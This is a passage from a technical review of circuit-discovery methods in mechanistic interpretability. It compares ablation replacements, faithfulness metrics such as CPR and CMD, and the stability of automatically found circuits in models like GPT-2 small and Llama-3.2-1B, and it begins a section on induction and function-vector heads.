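The corrected score depends on the value of the empty circuit, in which researchers ablate every component, and that value depends on the type of ablation. In the earlier example, the model was at 4, the circuit at 3 and the empty circuit at 1, which gave a corrected score of 67%. If the replacement values came from a prompt with the opposite answer, and the empty circuit therefore preferred the wrong name by 4, the same circuit would score (3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 88%. A circuit with no preference for either name would score 50%, because its value of 0 is halfway between the empty circuit's −4 and the model's 4.

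The sports task shows the same effect when the metric is accuracy. Pythia's accuracy is about one third, the chance level for three sports, when every component is mean-ablated, and 0% when every component is resampled. If the full model were always right, a circuit with 50% accuracy would therefore get a corrected score of 25% under mean ablation and 50% under resampling.

This correction can't explain why Zhang and colleagues got 96% with means when Wang and colleagues got 87%. On the original figures, the empty circuit would have to give the wrong name a logit about 7 higher than the right one, twice the model's margin in favor of the right name. Differences in the prompts or the averaging set are more likely causes.

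### Rewarding performance or rewarding a match

The two measures with which Mueller and colleagues replaced faithfulness judge a score of 150% differently. Both start from the corrected score, f, for a series of circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows. Higher is better, with no upper limit.
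- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1. The best value is 0.

A method whose circuits matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A CPR above 1 means the circuits outperform the model on average.

The method that did best overall came first on both measures. This was EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Below first place, the rankings differ considerably:

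| Task and model | Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| | EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| | UGS | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| | Random circuits | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | NAP-IG | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| | EAP-IG-inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| | EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| | EAP with mean ablation | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| | Random circuits | 0.26 | 0.74 |

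UGS (uniform gradient sampling) learns which connections to keep so that the output stays close to the full model's. On the indirect object task it ties for second on CMD but comes fifth on CPR, as expected, since it is trained to match the full model (a score of 1) rather than to maximize the score. NAP-IG, which scores single neurons instead of connections, comes first on CPR in the multiple-choice task but sixth out of seven methods on CMD. With mean ablation, EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG-inputs, does worse than random circuits on CPR but far better on CMD.

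However, the two columns describe different circuits. A series of circuits with a CPR of 2.30 would score 1.30 above the ideal on average, so its CMD would be at least 1.30. Exact edge patching has a CMD of 0.02 because Mueller and colleagues built separate circuits for each measure. For CPR they kept the components with the highest scores, which leaves out harmful ones. For CMD they kept those with the largest effects in either direction. The differences in ranking therefore reflect both the measure and the rule for selecting components.

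In a later competition on the same benchmark, different teams also led on the two measures. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, highlighted one team's improved edge selection for its CMD and another team's combination of several methods for its CPR. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the first team had a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 1.89, and the second had 0.03 and 2.43. The 0.01 difference in CMD is weak evidence that the measures rank the methods differently, and on multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model the combined method did better on both.

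CMD has critics too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that it penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. These components have large effects, so they enter the circuit early and lower its score. Yet Mueller and colleagues designed CMD to give credit for harmful components as well as helpful ones. The penalty arises because CMD covers small circuits as well as large ones. If a method adds the negative name movers before the heads they counteract, its small circuits will score badly, even if its larger ones match the model exactly.

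## What replaces a removed component: zero, mean, resampled or optimal values

Much of the variation in the indirect object circuit's score came from the values that researchers substituted for the ablated components. The rest of the network still computes with whatever it receives, so no replacement simply removes a component. Each replacement removes some information, keeps some, and may add false information.

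### What each value removes

An invented example shows the differences. Suppose that a component in GPT-2 small outputs two numbers. The first signals that the next word should be a name. It is 5 on every prompt of the indirect object task but averages 0.1 over ordinary text. The second signals which name is right, with +1 for Mary and −1 for John, and averages 0 in both settings. On a prompt where Mary is right, the replacements are:

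| Replacement | "A name comes next" | "Which name" | What the network loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 | Nothing |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Both signals |
| Mean over task prompts | 5 | 0 | Which name |
| Mean over ordinary text | 0.1 | 0 | Both signals, almost entirely |
| Value from a prompt where John is right | 5 | −1 | Which name, with a false signal in its place |

Miller and colleagues point out that means and resampled values remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. The choice of prompts therefore matters as much as the choice of a mean. A mean over task prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, while a mean over ordinary text removes nearly as much as zeros do.

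Procedures called mean ablation also differ in how they treat token positions, and this difference matters. Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean at each position, which keeps information about where a token is in the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which presents a method for finding backup heads, pools all positions into one mean, which removes this information.

A mean can also be a value that the component never produces. In the example, the second number is always +1 or −1 on task prompts, but mean ablation sets it to 0. Mueller and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer values from another prompt, which the component does produce. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give this argument less weight. They note that one neuron's value can usually be almost deduced from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to a single component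 creates a combination that never occurs naturally, even if the component's new value is realistic.

### A program with a known circuit

We don't know the true circuit in an ordinary trained network, so we can't check an ablation against it. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of their programs outputs the proportion of x's so far at each position. Given "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

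The compiled transformer has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. That head needs each token's position to average over the tokens so far, and it gets the positions through an edge directly from the input. The edge also carries the letters, but the head does not use the letters from this edge.

Suppose a researcher ablates this edge with values from the corrupted prompt "z, w, w, y, x". The letters change but the position information does not, so the head still receives all the information it uses and the output stays the same. Under resample ablation, then, the edge is not part of the circuit. Replacing the values with zeros removes the position information and makes the output wrong, so under zero ablation the edge is part of the circuit. Testing more prompts would not change either result.

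This had already affected a test of circuit discovery algorithms. Conmy and colleagues (2023) had tried three algorithms on this program and on another that reverses a sequence:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and dropping those with little effect.
- Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can ablate while keeping the output close to the full model's.
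- Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component.

Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms by varying the importance threshold for including a component and comparing the resulting circuits with a list of correct edges. The algorithms use resampled values or approximate their effect, but the list contained the edges that the programs need under zero ablation, and no algorithm recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues replaced the list with the edges needed under resampling, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

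However, Miller and colleagues also adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to rate edges directly. In the original test, both algorithms rated whole components, and the circuit then included every edge between two important components, even edges that might do nothing. ACDC already rated edges, so its improvement is the clearest evidence that the answer key was the problem.

### Fitting the replacement

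Li and Janson approach the matter from a specific question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component? Their answer, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average over prompts X of KL( M(X) ‖ M(X, a) )

Here M(X) is the full model's distribution over next tokens, and M(X, a) is its distribution when the component outputs a on every prompt. No formula gives a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They measure the component's importance by the loss that remains.

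No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than a\*, the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are also constants, so a\* is at least as good as either by definition. Using the value from a randomly drawn prompt gives an average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

The minimum is meant to separate two kinds of damage. Li and Janson call the loss of useful information "deletion" and the harm from misleading information "spoofing". Suppose a model names Mary or John with complete certainty, and one component determines which. Without that component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each name, which has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the original output. If the researcher instead takes the component's value from a John prompt and inserts it while the model runs on a Mary prompt, the model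 becomes certain of John and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so spoofing accounts for the difference.

Spoofing can also occur when the inserted value conflicts with information from other components, which may put later layers in states that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation minimizes both forms of spoofing but can't rule them out, since every value a component can take might carry some information to the network.

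Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers on the indirect object task. They distinguished resampling from a random prompt in the task from resampling from a matched prompt, the same sentence with three unrelated names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched-prompt ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | Mean loss |
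|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Mean over matched prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

For the median component, fitting the replacement constant removes about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of this excess loss to spoofing. Zero ablation also produces the component ranking that differs most from those of the other methods.

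How closely optimal and matched-prompt ablation agree depends on the column. The median losses are similar, but the mean loss is more than eight times as high with matched prompts, so some components must look far more important under that method. The correlation of 0.907 shows that the two methods mostly rank components in the same order, but it is weaker evidence that either ranking is right, especially as Li and Janson argue elsewhere that their method improves on matched prompts.

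### What optimal ablation changes in practice

Li and Janson applied the method to circuit discovery, factual recall and the reading of predictions from a model's middle layers.

For circuits, Li and Janson searched for the best subgraph of GPT-2 small under each kind of ablation. With 1,000 edges on the indirect object task, the loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random prompts. We should expect some advantage, because the constants were fitted to reduce the same loss used as the score. But Li and Janson put their method at a disadvantage by using one constant for all token positions, and a fitted constant is not guaranteed to outperform a matched prompt, which can leak information about the original prompt.

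The replacement method also affected how well the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand compared with other circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made one. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-made one had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since the hand-made circuit came from a careful study and arguably contains the important components. Their argument is convincing only to readers who already trust that circuit.

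For factual recall, Li and Janson repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the prompt's last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Around layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Li and Janson fitted the constant to maximize recovery, which may have raised the peak but doesn't explain the fall elsewhere. They still scored the results by probability, which exaggerates peaks.

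In the last application, they replaced the outputs of the later attention layers at the final token with constants and looked at what the model then predicted. In GPT-2 XL, this prediction came within a loss of 0.01 of the model's real output from about layer 35 of 48. The tuned lens, an established method that trains a linear map for the same purpose, did not get that close at any layer.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is less favourable to fitted constants. They ran EAP, the gradient-based discovery method, with three kinds of replacement. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the distance between circuit and model (CMD, where 0 is best) was 0.03 with matched prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with fitted constants. Mueller and colleagues expected matched prompts to do best because the benchmark also uses them to score the finished circuits. They had also fitted the constants in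 advance, whereas Li and Janson fit them together with the circuit. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, matched prompts came last, scoring 0.73 out of 1 for identifying the correct edges, against 0.78 for means and 0.77 for fitted constants.

### Whether a clear question settles the choice

Miller and colleagues think that a circuit's definition determines part of the method. If researchers define a circuit as a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, they should test it at those positions. Beyond that, Miller and colleagues write, "there often isn't a clearly correct methodology." The opposing view is that a sufficiently clear question always determines which ablation to use. For example, someone who wants to know what it would take to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zeros, because the removed components then contribute nothing.

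The compiled program supports the opposing view. Using zeros identifies everything the program needs, while using resampled values identifies the edges that carry differences between prompts. Once a researcher specifies which of these the circuit should contain, the choice of replacement value is settled. Miller and colleagues reason similarly about the indirect object task, recommending zeros for finding a circuit that includes the decision to produce a name, and means for one that takes this decision as given.

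The choice is less clear in a trained network. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes the information that a name comes next, but so does replacing it with its mean over ordinary text, and zeros may also do a good deal of other damage. So the goal of capturing the whole task in the circuit doesn't determine which replacement to use.

Means and resampled values are harder still to choose between, because over the same prompts both remove only what varies. Let f(x, y) be the output when the circuit processes prompt x and everything else has the values y from another prompt. One precise question is how the circuit does, on average, when the rest of the network is processing some other prompt:

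average over y of f(x, y)

Resampling many times directly estimates the average of f(x, y) over y. Mean ablation computes f(x, average of y), which is the same only if the output depends linearly on y, and in a transformer it generally doesn't. A mean or a fitted constant is better suited to testing how well the circuit performs when the rest of the network gives no hint of the answer. The two tests can give very different results, as with the sports circuit, whose accuracy is 0% under resampling and far higher under means.

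The opposing view is therefore right in principle, but a question precise enough to determine the replacement value almost describes the ablation itself. Most circuit papers address the question "Does this circuit perform the task?", which is not that precise.

Li and Janson's question has a single answer, but they concede that "importance" has no exact definition and that fitted constants may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste capacity. However, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small suggest that networks keep some spare capacity.

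### What recent circuit studies use

Circuit studies from 2025 and 2026 have not converged on one replacement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code with most weights held at zero. For each of 20 tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside it was fixed at its mean over the pretraining data. This test is stricter than one that uses the mean over task prompts, because the circuit itself must supply whatever distinguishes the task from ordinary code. Their circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. They helped the pruned models somewhat by fitting a scale and shift to the final logits, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

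Mueller and colleagues use matched prompts and fix the pairs in advance because the second prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt contains a random name, for instance, the circuit's task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is different from producing the right name at all.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces removed components with their means over a dataset in all its evaluations. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to low-resource languages, also uses means, because its method for finding circuits measures activations relative to a mean. Faithfulness varied more when it used zeros as a check. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a comparison set of heads scored higher than the circuit on several languages, even though removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit.

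*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then tests the resulting circuits by replacing the values of ablated edges with values from corrupted prompts. When mean values were used instead, some of its docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Sensitivity to the choice of replacement value seems to grow with the share of edges ablated, which is a particular problem for small circuits. The paper therefore states that its edge counts do not imply that a circuit works with all other activity set to zero.

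Some findings hold when the replacement value changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* replaced removed components with zeros to test whether ablating one task's circuit harms that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, ablating the task's own circuit mostly did not do more harm. Repeating the test with means gave accuracy drops that correlated with the originals at 0.97 and led to the same conclusion. Comparing one ablated circuit with another probably helped, because it cancels some of the damage that any ablation does.

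*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples teach a model to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of heads reduced the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised the ordinary sums to 100%, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values from specific prompts. This is strong evidence that the heads matter, but accuracies of 0% and 100% can't show smaller differences between the methods.

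*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that sensitivity to the replacement can also depend on how researchers rank components. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time is a poor way to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because the backup heads matter little while the main heads are working. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. A ranking that accounts for the loss of other heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement tested.

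## Whether the same circuit is found twice

Researchers increasingly find circuits with automatic searches instead of by hand. Such a search reduces tens of thousands of estimated effects to one list of connections, so the circuit is a summary statistic. If the search finds the mechanism behind a behaviour, repeating it with other prompts of the same kind should give roughly the same list. It often doesn't, though how much this matters depends on how researchers compare the lists.

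### How gradients select a circuit

To measure exactly how much each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges matters, a researcher would have to patch every edge in a separate run, for every pair of prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP). It estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts from two forward runs and one backward run:

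1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and store the activation on every edge.
2. Work backwards from the output metric to get its gradient at each edge, which is the rate at which the metric changes when the clean activation changes slightly.
3. Multiply the two: score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient.
4. Average the scores over all pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k.

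Multiplying by the gradient assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one, which is often wrong. In the small docstring model, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. Even so, EAP was better on average at recovering manually identified circuits than ACDC, which patches edges exactly.

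The estimate fails badly where the metric is flat at the clean activation, because the gradient there is zero even if patching the edge would change the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged the gradient over five points between the clean and the corrupted prompt. This method, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), later did best overall in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues also deleted any that no longer connected the input to the output.

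### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues tested how stable these circuits are in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the indirect object task and two others. In subject-verb agreement, the model must choose a singular or plural verb. In the greater-than task, it must continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

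Their main test was the bootstrap. From the original dataset they drew prompts at random with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and ran the whole search again. They did this 100 times and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts, except for subject-verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase. The mean overlaps were:

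| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
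| | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Mean reported | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The headline figures, 0.561 for the bootstrap and 0.799 for paraphrases, cover different tasks. On the five combinations of task and model with both scores, the bootstrap average falls to 0.43. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement means little, because the default search returned a circuit with a single edge.

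Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. One reason to doubt this is that bootstrap circuits differed from each other far more than circuits from new datasets did. A bootstrap imitates drawing new data, so the two should vary about equally when the datasets are the same size. The bootstrap circuits were also much less accurate. On the indirect object task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B did not match the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap, compared with 15% with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in something besides the sampling, such as the size of the datasets.

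### Why small errors change the list

Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the scores of single edges. They measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching, and found that an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its mean. EAP's estimates of these effects often varied by more than their mean.

An edge's average score can be precise even when its scores vary widely between prompts. With 1,000 prompts, if the standard deviation of the scores is as large as their mean, the average is uncertain by only about 3%. Errors of this size can still change which edges make the cut-off. In an invented example, five strong edges each carry 15% of an effect, fifteen weak edges share the remaining 25% about equally, and the researcher keeps ten edges. The five strong edges are always kept, but which five weak edges are kept depends on small errors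 in their scores. Two such circuits typically share six or seven of their ten edges, for a Jaccard index of about 0.5, yet both carry 83% of the effect.

The Jaccard index is also a strict measure. Two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have twelve distinct edges in total, so they score 8/12, or 0.67. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges. To reach 0.8, which Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, they must share about 89%.

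Another of their results shows more agreement than the averages do. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they varied the resampling and several search settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and the four most frequent each appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### The same error from different edges

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. They measured each circuit's error (the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's) and its overlap with the median circuit of the set. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the median circuit is the one with 28 edges. The numbers of shared edges below were calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

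| Estimate | Replacement values | Scores combined by | Error | Edges | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Mean | Sum | 0.19 | 28 | 28 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Corrupted prompt | Sum | 0.20 | 16 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Gradient at the two ends only | Corrupted prompt | Sum | 0.20 | 16 | 13 | 0.419 |
| EAP | Corrupted prompt | Sum | 0.20 | 23 | 15 | 0.417 |
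| EAP-IG (inputs) | Mean at each position | Sum | 0.41 | 33 | 14 | 0.298 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Corrupted prompt | Sum | 0.20 | 17 | 4 | 0.098 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Corrupted prompt | Median | 0.20 | 10 | 3 | 0.086 |

Six of the seven circuits have an error of 0.19 or 0.20, so by this measure they are interchangeable. Their overlap with the 28-edge circuit ranges from 0.086 to 1.

Size explains part of the range. One 16-edge circuit lies entirely inside the 28-edge circuit but scores only 0.571, and no ten-edge circuit could score above 10/28, or 0.36. But size can't explain why seven of the ten edges in the last row's circuit are missing from the 28-edge circuit. The settings for this ten-edge circuit differ from those for that 16-edge circuit only in combining scores with a median instead of a sum. Yet the two circuits share at most three edges, so their Jaccard index is at most 3/23,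 or 0.13.

Equal errors could mean that the circuits do the task equally well, or that the error hardly depends on which edges a circuit has. Results from the other tasks suggest the latter. On the indirect object task in the same model, circuits with 3 and 12 edges both had an error of 0.69. In the base Llama model, circuits with 7 and 117 edges both had an error of 0.64. The patched-in values may determine almost all of the output when circuits are this small, in which case an error of 0.20 on the greater-than task could be close to what an empty circuit would get. Méloux and colleagues' comparison includes no empty or random circuit, so it can't rule this out.

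Every Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts in the indirect object task and 73% in subject-verb agreement, so differences between these circuits don't show that good explanations can differ. GPT-2 small provides better evidence on the indirect object task, where a 5-edge circuit and a 20-edge circuit had errors of 0.10 and 0.11 but shared only one edge.

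A functional measure such as circuit error can miss structural differences when weak edges near the cut-off replace one another, as in the invented example, or when different edges carry the same information. It may also be too coarse to detect what an edge does. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can overstate differences that have little effect on the circuit's function.

Circuits with similar structures may not function similarly either. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit that names the country for a capital city with one that names the category of a thing, such as gems for diamonds. Their heads and MLP layers had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. Some edges also matter far more than others. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely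 unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges, while methods that scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer highly avoided this failure.

### Sampling noise or several right answers

Using more prompts reduces sampling noise, but if several circuits fit the model equally well, two searches can disagree even with unlimited data. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since noise and approximation error could also produce unstable circuits.

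The clearest demonstration comes from networks small enough to search completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit and found many that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. For a single circuit, they found several incompatible accounts of what its neurons compute. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because XOR has only four possible inputs and all of them can be tested.

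Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They used gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, zeroing the contribution of the rest. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. On the indirect object task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both ranked the right name above the other one on every prompt. The two circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though random circuits of these sizes would have an index of about 1.9%.

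They argue that such circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active while the model runs normally, but their own results make this less clear. When they removed the smaller circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though the remaining network still contained all but 96 of the larger circuit's edges. Either the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the larger circuit does the task only when the rest of the network is inactive. In both cases, the two circuits are not independent mechanisms working side by side.

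Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all of them, which they take as evidence against a common core. But an intersection can never grow as more circuits are added, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 edges alone also produced the right name on over 90% of prompts, so they look much like a common core.

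They reduced these 11 edges to three that still achieved 86.7%. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. The three-edge circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so it attends evenly to the whole prompt. It then probably lowers each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs, which lowers the repeated name's logit most. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

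When Chen and colleagues removed these three edges from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they banned the edges from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. They still found accurate circuits for ABBA prompts alone and for BABA prompts alone. Each is an easier task because the right name is always in the same place.

The number of circuits that fit also depends on the loss used to measure fit. Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, to compare a loss based only on the right answer with the KL divergence from the full model's output. On the indirect object task, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 with the first loss and 0.340 with KL divergence. On the docstring task, it was 0.109 and 0.344. Requiring a circuit to match the whole output distribution therefore rules out many alternatives,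 though far from all. Chen and colleagues argue instead that KL divergence retains edges that have little to do with the task and makes the search look more stable than it is.

### Comparing heads, connections or weights

Researchers also compare circuits between models, where the unit of comparison matters. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (July 2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, each with 1,024 attention heads.

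Sheng and Fu ranked the heads in each circuit by how many selected connections ran through them. Many heads were tied, and most of the apparent agreement between networks arose because the program settled ties by taking heads in numerical order. Under that rule, the top tens had an average Jaccard index of 0.666. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

They also compared groups of connections, defined by layer, type of component and role in the task. The index was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. They scored individual weights with a method adapted from EAP-IG, and the networks' top tens had no weights in common. Low overlap is unsurprising, since separately trained networks are unlikely to use the same numbered head for the same job.

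A high index can be just as uninformative. When Sheng and Fu repeated the search on the same network, the groups of connections had an index of 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse network, random selections of the same size had an index of 0.75 to 0.77, presumably because there were few groups to choose from.

Other findings changed less. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of subgraph: a compact circuit that preserves the right answer, a broader one that also includes the components that route information, and the smallest one they found that kept the loss within a set budget. They ranked three training procedures by the size of each kind of circuit. The ranking by compact circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the search. The other two rankings stayed the same whether they treated a head's queries and keys, which together determine where it attends, as one node or two. The ranking did differ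 between loss budgets of 0.04 and 0.08. Stable sizes also don't show that repeated searches found the same components.

### How much of the variance researchers can remove

Wu and colleagues partly answer these results by distinguishing three kinds of variation: variation due to resampling, variation due to rephrasing, and variation in faithfulness between prompts. They think better estimates can reduce the variation due to resampling, and they consider the variation between prompts largely benign.

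CEAP corrects a flaw in EAP-IG. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, an edge's activation may change quickly at some points and barely at others. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, whereas CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step. Suppose that an activation stays constant in the first half, where the gradient is 4, and rises by 10 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 2, so EAP-IG gives a score of 2 × 10, or 20. CEAP gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 10, or 0, which is right because the activation changed only where the metric did not respond to it.

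Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, and the same three tasks that Méloux and colleagues used. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting circuits separately for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful. Some of the instability in earlier results therefore came from estimation error.

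Wu and colleagues built a circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect object and greater-than tasks. These results seem to conflict with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. However, they built each circuit from a whole dataset, which averages over differences between prompts, and they did not paraphrase the agreement task.

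If each template has its own circuit, a circuit averaged over several templates may not describe what the model does on any of them. Wu and colleagues say in their conference abstract that it is impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. In the full paper's abstract, they say only that it may be challenging, but in the main text they call it infeasible.

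They also tested whether sparsity helps, using weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues had trained on code. As sparsity increased, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may have merged their mechanisms for each task, or simply used the same few components for more purposes.

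## Which attention heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as its main source: induction heads and function vector heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them and found that which kind matters more depends on which of two quantities is used to define in-context learning.

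### Two kinds of head

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "the Dursleys" appeared earlier in a text and "Durs" has just appeared again, the head attends to the token that followed "Durs" the first time and raises that token's logit. An induction head relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer. The indirect object circuit contains heads of both kinds.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by two properties: it attends to the token that came next last time, and it raises that token's logit. Yin and Steinhardt's score measures only where the head attends. They show the model 50 random tokens twice in a row and compute:

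induction score = average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy

A high-scoring head doesn't necessarily copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, two of the ten highest-scoring heads made the right token less likely.

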